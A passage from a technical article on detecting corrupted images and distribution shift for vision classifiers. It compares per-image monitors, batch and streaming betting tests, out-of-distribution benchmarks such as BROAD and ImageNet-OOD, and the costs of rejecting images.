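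Results on real weather give the objection more support and show that the choice of training damage matters. On driving photographs taken in heavy rain, a monitor trained without weather effects had an AUROC of 65.0%, while one trained with synthetic weather had 88.5%. Adding synthetic weather raised the AUROC on all seven sets of heavy-weather photographs, by 3 to 24 points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions keeps ImageNet-C a test of how systems handle unexpected corruptions. The rule matters less in practice for JPEG compression, because engineers can usually expect it and generate as many training examples as they need.

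Training on a corruption is not always enough to make it detectable either. The training pool included brightening, but the monitor stays at about 48% on the three mildest levels of the same corruption. A single image contains little evidence of whether someone brightened it or the scene was already bright.

### Why fifty images are easier to judge than one

Suppose again that clean and corrupted scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means δ apart. The AUROC for a single image is then Φ(δ/√2), so an AUROC of 60% corresponds to δ = √2 × 0.253 = 0.36. Averaging n independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 1/√n but leaves the means δ apart, so the gap becomes δ√n standard deviations. With 50 images, the gap is 0.36 × 7.07 = 2.53 standard deviations, and the AUROC for telling a corrupted batch from a clean one is Φ(2.53/√2), or about 96%.

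The last column of the table gives the batch size n needed to catch 95% of corrupted batches while flagging 5% of clean ones. This requires δ√n = 3.29, so n = (3.29/δ)².

| AUROC for one image | Example | δ | AUROC for 10 images | AUROC for 50 images | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Softmax confidence on JPEG in CIFAR-10-C, all severities | 0.18 | 65% | 81% | about 340 |
| 60% | – | 0.36 | 79% | 96% | about 85 |
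| 69% | Softmax confidence on JPEG at severity 5, rough estimate for ViT-B/16 | 0.70 | 94% | over 99.9% | about 22 |
| 77.5% | MOODv2 on JPEG at severity 5 | 1.07 | 99% | over 99.9% | about 10 |

Halving δ quadruples the number of images needed, so a better score is still useful. Averaging cannot help when the corruption leaves the mean score unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n instead of 1/n. With ρ = 0.1, 50 images are equivalent to only about 8.5 independent ones, and the batch AUROC falls from 96% to 77%. No batch, however large, can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 10 independent images. Nightfall or a new location can also shift all the scores together, which would trigger an alarm even without corruption.

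The corruption must also affect most of the batch. If only one image in ten is corrupted, the average moves a tenth as much, and the AUROC for batches of 50 images is about 57%.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting a shift between two sets of data and found that statistical tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier worked best. Later methods replace the simple average with a more sensitive test. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and tests its scores. This detected blur, swirling and noise in CIFAR-10 images even when the classifier was weak. Detectron, described in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025), works with fewer than 100 images. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on the new batch. If they disagree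 easily, the batch has probably shifted.

### Watching a stream without piling up false alarms

A camera delivers images continuously, so false alarms accumulate when each batch is tested. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent batches is 64%.

The test in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream runs. It measures evidence of a shift as winnings from a series of bets, one on each new score. The wealth starts at 1, and the bets are designed so that its expected value stays at 1 if there is no shift. Ville's inequality then implies that, without a shift, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

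To make the bets fair, the test has to know how likely each outcome is. It ranks each new score among the scores of n clean calibration images, which gives n + 1 possible positions. If there is no shift, the probability that the t-th new image lands in position j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new images that landed there. With 20 calibration images, each position starts at 1/21. If the first image lands in the top position, the probability of that position rises to 2/22, because the gap above the highest calibration score is now more likely to be a wide one.

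Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λZ. Z is the image's position on a scale from 0 to 1 minus its expected position, and λ is a stake between −1 and 1 that the test adjusts using past results. An image 0.4 above its expected position raises the wealth by 20% if λ is 0.5. A negative λ raises the wealth when scores are unusually low, so the direction of the shift doesn't need to be known in advance. A second version bets on scores moving towards both extremes or towards the middle, so it can detect changes that leave the average position at one half.

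Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-20. They used the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the score, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The table shows how many severity 5 images it took for each test to raise an alarm in 80% of runs.

| Clean calibration images | Kuang and Xia | Growing reference set | Fixed reference set with a safety margin |
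|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The growing reference set adds every new image to the calibration images. After a shift, it fills up with corrupted images, so later corrupted images start to look normal. The safety margin in the last column allows for errors in a small calibration set, but it also cancels much of the signal.

These results pool all fifteen corruptions, with ten runs each, so a test could reach 80% while missing three corruptions completely. Brightness, pixelate and JPEG are the likely candidates, since they were the hardest to detect with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10-C.

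A small calibration set also limits detection, no matter how long one waits. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible score distribution, it detects a shift of δ in normal scores with probability at most Φ(δ√n − 1.645), where n is the number of calibration images. For an AUROC of 60%, this maximum is 48% with 20 calibration images, 81% with 50 and 97% with 100. For an AUROC of 55%, it is 35% with 50. Clean images are usually easy to get, so there is little reason to use so few.

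### How long a vision transformer takes to raise the alarm

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, ran a similar betting test on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using the softmax entropies of a ViT-B/16. Their method also addresses late failures. If a camera works normally for months before it fails, a test that bets throughout gradually loses wealth that it must then win back. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among strategies that start at different times, so one that starts just after the failure has lost nothing.

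The table shows the median number of corrupted images before an alarm, for different numbers of clean reference images and of clean images at the start of the stream.

| Corruption group | 100 reference images, none first | 100 reference images, 8,000 first | 1,000 reference images, none first | 1,000 reference images, 8,000 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 16.5 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| Blur | 26.5 | 84 | 16.5 | 45 |
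| Noise | 30 | 119 | 18 | 54.5 |
| Digital | 177.5 | 1,064.5 | 27.5 | 130.5 |

The digital group, which Hendrycks and Dietterich define as contrast, elastic transform, pixelate and JPEG, is the slowest to detect throughout. Pixelate and JPEG are probably the slow ones, because they reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy far less than the other two. With 1,000 reference images, the test still detected every corruption in every run, and the typical delay for the digital group was about 130 images when the corruption followed a long clean period.

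The test fails mainly on brightness, which it often missed in 2,000 corrupted images when it had 250 reference images or fewer. The cause is the safety margin, which this test also uses. The average position of corrupted scores among clean ones is the AUROC, and the test's wealth grows steadily only if the AUROC differs from 50% by more than the margin. The margin is about 14 points with 100 reference images, 9 with 250 and 4 with 1,000. With 100 images, a corruption therefore needs an AUROC above roughly 64%. In BROAD, softmax confidence reached 62.8% on brightness for the vision transformer, just below that threshold.

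An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that an earlier kind of betting test often missed a change in class proportions that lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

### What each approach costs and where it fits

The trained monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds per image to an object detector that takes 4.87, which increases the total time, including image loading, by about 4%. Preparing the monitor is more work, because someone has to choose the degradations, train it, and set its threshold on clean images from the camera in use. Changing the camera may require a new threshold, and changing the backbone requires a new monitor. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, Becker and colleagues' monitor still misses 26% of corrupted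 images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5.

It suits services that must judge each image separately. If users upload photographs from many sources, one heavily compressed file may arrive among hundreds of good ones, and a test on averages would not detect it.

Stream tests suit a fixed camera or processing pipeline where a fault persists, for example after a software update lowers the JPEG quality setting. They can reuse the classifier's output and need no examples of damage. But they cannot identify which images are corrupted, and dozens or hundreds of images may pass before the alarm. Liu and colleagues' test also needs more time and memory as the stream gets longer. Its faster version takes 43 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory for 12,000 images, and a computer with 32 gigabytes can handle only about 20,000. A camera that takes one picture a second would reach that limit in under six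 hours, so it would have to test only a sample of its images.

The two approaches can also work together, because a stream test accepts any score fixed in advance. After a long clean period, using the monitor's score instead of softmax entropy would probably shorten the delay in detecting JPEG and pixelate to a few dozen images. Even perfect separation would not trigger an immediate alarm, because each bet can multiply the wealth by only a limited amount. The monitor's score would help less with mild brightness, where its AUROC is 54.7% and detection would take nearly 400 images even when averaging over independent ones.

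## Should a corrupted image be rejected at all?

Rejecting a corrupted image is worthwhile if the classifier is likely to get it wrong and a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary rejection. Strongly blurred images usually meet these conditions, but brightened images often do not. Researchers disagree about the general rule because they want to use detectors for different purposes.

### Three positions

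The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each position. "Dog" stands for any class the classifier has learned.

| Image | Flag every shift | Flag only errors | Flag only unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean dog, misclassified | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Foggy dog, classified correctly | Flag | Accept | Accept |
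| Foggy dog, misclassified | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| Object of an unknown class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

One view is that a detector should flag every shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that raising a warning can be easier than making a classifier robust. Many detectors also run after the classifier and leave its accuracy on clean images unchanged, whereas training for robustness may lower it. Sometimes a shift matters even when the classifier is still right. A security team may want to know about a failed attack, and a dirty lens needs cleaning.

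**Flagging only errors.** Averly and Chao (2023) call an image in-distribution if a given model classifies it correctly, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The same foggy photo of a dog can therefore be in-distribution for one model but not for another. The argument is that detection exists to prevent failures, so rejecting a correct answer gains nothing. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, list three other groups that take the same approach. All four groups found that no newer detector beat softmax confidence at catching failures.

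A detector could flag only unfamiliar objects, an approach that Jingkang Yang, Zhou and Liu (2023) call full-spectrum detection. They argue that a model should generalise to a dog photographed in fog, since generalisation is the main goal of machine learning, and they count all covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from the same year, adopted this rule and found that detectors did much worse than in the traditional test, which has no covariate-shifted images in its in-distribution set.

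The last two positions differ only on images of known objects that the classifier mislabels. Full-spectrum detection accepts those images, so a system that uses it needs another safeguard against errors such as labelling a dog in fog "cat".

### Catching the errors that a corruption causes

BROAD also includes a test of error detection, which compares corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong with clean images that it gets right. The table gives results for the vision transformer at severity 5. The first column uses only clean images and compares those the classifier gets wrong with those it gets right.

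| Score (AUROC, %) | Clean images | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.2 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| Maximum logit | 80.6 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 89.1 |
| Energy | 78.4 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 87.8 |
| GradNorm | 68.0 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 85.4 |
| ViM | 75.7 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 54.9 | 99.8 | 99.99 | 96.9 | 99.7 (doubtful) |
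| Mixture of five fast scores | 85.8 | 99.97 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 94.9 |

On this test, softmax confidence reaches 92.0% for brightness, although its AUROC for detecting the shift is only 62.8%. The classifier still gets 76% of the brightened images right, usually with about the same confidence as before. This test excludes those images, which count as misses in shift detection.

In the published figures, the classifier gets 23.9% of brightened images wrong and 85.3% of clean ones right. So in about 20% of random pairs of one brightened and one clean image (0.239 × 0.853), it gets the brightened image wrong and the clean one right. Softmax confidence orders 92% of those pairs correctly. Since it orders 62.8% of all pairs correctly, it must order only about 55% of the remaining pairs correctly. It can therefore miss most of the brightened images that the classifier gets right and still catch most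 of those it gets wrong.

The doubtful entry is probably a mistake in the published results. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance barely separates wrong answers from right ones on clean images, and its AUROC on snow is less than one point higher for detecting errors than for detecting the shift. On brightness, this gap is 13 points for the vision transformer but about one point for ResNet-50.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues observe that the scores rank similarly in both tests, and suggest that a detector may not have to choose between the two aims. The design of the error test weakens this conclusion, because the test contains no correctly classified corrupted images. A detector that flagged every corrupted image and no clean one would score 100%, even though it would be a poor detector for someone who wants to flag only errors.

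### Do detectors notice new objects or new appearances?

The third position needs a test in which objects change but image style does not. Many collections of "unfamiliar" images also come from different sources, so a detector can score well on them by detecting the difference in style. Yang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that standard ImageNet comes from. They removed the 1,000 known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them, and left out living things because their categories overlap. After checking the rest by hand, they kept 31,807 images in 637 classes.

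They tested nine detection methods on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives averages for six of the methods. In the second column, the detector has to accept clean images of known objects, and in the third, corrupted ones. In the fourth, it has to accept correctly classified ImageNet-C images and flag both misclassified ones and unfamiliar objects, which is a stricter test of error detection than BROAD's. The last column gives the share of correctly classified ImageNet-C images that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of the unfamiliar objects.

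| Score | Unfamiliar against clean known (AUROC, %) | Unfamiliar against corrupted known (AUROC, %) | All errors against correct ImageNet-C (AUROC, %) | Correct ImageNet-C images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 55.5 | 80.8 | 53.6 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 76.9 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 70.7 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 57.1 | 91.7 |
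| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 51.9 | 92.3 |

ViM and softmax confidence detect unfamiliar objects equally well when all images are clean. When the known images are corrupted, ViM does worse than chance, so it usually scores a corrupted photograph of a dog as more unusual than a clean photograph of an unknown object. At the threshold in the last column, ViM rejects 85% of the corrupted images that the classifier gets right, compared with 22% of the clean ones. Softmax confidence is the least affected of the six methods, but it still rejects more than half of the corrupted images that the classifier gets right.

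In one example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an uncorrupted photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. The zoomed image scored as more normal than 95% of the unfamiliar objects by softmax confidence, but only 62% by ViM. Before the zoom, the ViM figure was more than 99%.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on untrained ResNet-50s with random weights, and the detectors still tended to score strongly blurred images as anomalous and noisy ones as normal. Detection on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance.

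Whether a new detection score is an improvement also depends on the position taken. Maximum logit beats softmax confidence by 0.7 points at separating unfamiliar objects from clean images of known ones, but it is slightly worse at separating them from correctly classified images (86.3% against 86.9%). Its gain comes from misclassified images, which it separates from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 61.8%, against 54.7% for softmax confidence. Under full-spectrum detection, this is an improvement, because a misclassified image of a known object should still be accepted. If the goal is to catch errors, it is a fault, because misclassified images should be rejected too.

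These results may not carry over to vision transformers. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance is among the weakest scores here, but in BROAD it had the highest average of the 17 existing scores for the vision transformer. Only the mixtures of several scores did better.

### When the unfamiliar objects are corrupted too

ImageNet-OOD compares corrupted images of known objects with clean images of unfamiliar ones, but fog in front of a camera would affect images of both. Two recent papers report results for CLIP with both groups corrupted, and those results seem to conflict.

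Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, tested a detector built on a CLIP ViT-B/16. It compares an image with descriptions of the known classes and with other descriptions, such as "an unrelated object". An image looks normal if its best match among the known classes accounts for a large share of the total similarity. On clean images, the AUROC averages 92.6% over four sets of unfamiliar images. When they added increasing noise or blur to both the familiar and unfamiliar images, the AUROC stayed stable or fell gradually for most corruptions, with a clearer drop under strong impulse noise. They chart these results without listing the values. Rewording the class descriptions also changed performance, and larger changes tended to lower it more.

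In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied all fifteen corruptions at severity 5 to ImageNet and to five sets of unfamiliar images. The table averages the results over the five sets. RegNetY is a convolutional network. MCM is softmax confidence computed from CLIP's similarities between an image and the known class descriptions, and LoCoOp learns the wording of those descriptions from a few examples.

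| Network | Score | Clean (AUROC, %) | Severity 5 (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY | Softmax confidence | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| RegNetY | GradNorm | 57.3 | 77.4 |
| RegNetY | Nearest neighbours | 75.9 | 37.8 |
| RegNetY | ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 |
| RegNetY | DART | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | MCM | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LoCoOp | 97.1 | 84.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DART | 99.7 | 96.3 |

The four existing CLIP detectors in this comparison lose 11 to 18.5 points, which is too much to call them stable. The disagreement is most likely because the 2026 tests used only the highest severity and included weather and digital corruptions as well as noise and blur.

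DART, the new method, assumes that images arrive in batches containing both known and unfamiliar objects under the same corruption. It tracks the average features of each group as conditions change:

1. For the first batch, split the images into two groups by softmax confidence, placing the threshold where it best separates the two groups of scores. Average the features of each group to get a "known" and an "unfamiliar" prototype.
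2. Give each image in the next batch a score of 1 − a/(a + b), where a is its distance to the known prototype and b its distance to the unfamiliar one. An image with a = 2 and b = 6 scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Unlike the other scores described here, a higher value means a more familiar image.
3. Split the batch again using these scores, discard outliers, and move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
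4. Every ten batches, check against softmax confidence whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swap them if so.

DART does this separately at several layers and averages the scores. It needs no training images, so it has no clean reference data that could become outdated. Lee, Yang and colleagues say that ViM and nearest neighbours fail because their reference data becomes outdated.

Outdated reference data could explain a fall to 50%, but ViM fell to 30%, which means it usually rates corrupted known images as stranger than the unfamiliar ones. Some other difference between the two groups must remain. It may come from file preparation, since the released ImageNet-C files have extra JPEG compression that other datasets may lack when a research team corrupts them itself. DART could also benefit from this difference. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, its AUROC rises from 90.9%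 on clean images to 93.0% on heavily corrupted ones, although damage should make scenes harder to recognise. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects, its AUROC falls from 99.8% to 66.6%.

Another experiment shows that DART can detect the corruption instead of the unfamiliar object. Lee, Yang and colleagues applied the same corruption to images of known and unfamiliar objects, but at different severities. With known objects at severity 1 and unfamiliar ones at severity 5, the AUROC was 100%. When the severities were swapped, it was 0.3%, so DART ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. They reasonably consider such a split unlikely for a single camera, but photographs that users upload could easily differ in this way.

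The main tests also used batches in which half the images were unfamiliar. When only a tenth were unfamiliar, DART's AUROC on a ResNet-50 with clean images fell from 96.5% to 70.3%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly brought it back to 96.2%, but a new installation may be unable to get balanced batches. On ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, DART reached 68.6% under corruption, compared with 72.4% for an earlier method that stores training features.

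### A decision with costs

Whether to reject a corrupted image depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 2, rejecting a correct one (a false alarm) carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting a wrong one carries none. If the error rate is e, the average penalty per image is 2e when every image is accepted and 1 − e when every image is rejected. Rejecting every image gives the lower penalty when e is above one third.

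The table applies these costs to 1,000 images of known objects at severity 5, with error rates from BROAD's vision transformer. Brightness is the mild corruption and defocus blur is the severe one. The hypothetical error detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 83% if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| Policy | Brightness: 240 wrong, 760 right | Defocus blur: 580 wrong, 420 right |
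|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | 480 | 1,160 |
| Reject every image | 760 | 420 |
| Reject what the error detector flags | 296 | 432 |

For brightness, the error detector is the best choice. It misses 72 wrong answers, for a penalty of 144, and rejects 152 right ones. Flagging every shifted image is the worst policy here, and the penalty rises as a shift detector catches more of them. A shift detector that flagged a random half of the brightened images would have a penalty of 620, compared with 480 for no detector.

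For blur, rejecting everything incurs a slightly smaller penalty than using the error detector, because so few of the answers are right. Shift detection is useful here and easy, since the vision transformer's best score detects this blur almost perfectly. Accepting every known object, as recommended in full-spectrum detection, would incur nearly three times the penalty.

A higher penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If the penalty is 10 units, rejecting every image gives a lower total penalty than accepting every image once the error rate exceeds 9%. The classifier gets 15% of even clean images wrong, so no group of images is safe to accept without checks. For 1,000 clean images, using the same error detector would give a total penalty of about 610, compared with 853 for rejecting them all. For brightened images, rejecting them all is better, with a total of 760 compared with 872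 for the error detector. It is therefore useful to know that an image has been brightened, even though most brightened images are harmless.

An image of an unfamiliar object should be rejected at any of these penalties, whether or not the image is corrupted, because every label the classifier can give it is wrong.
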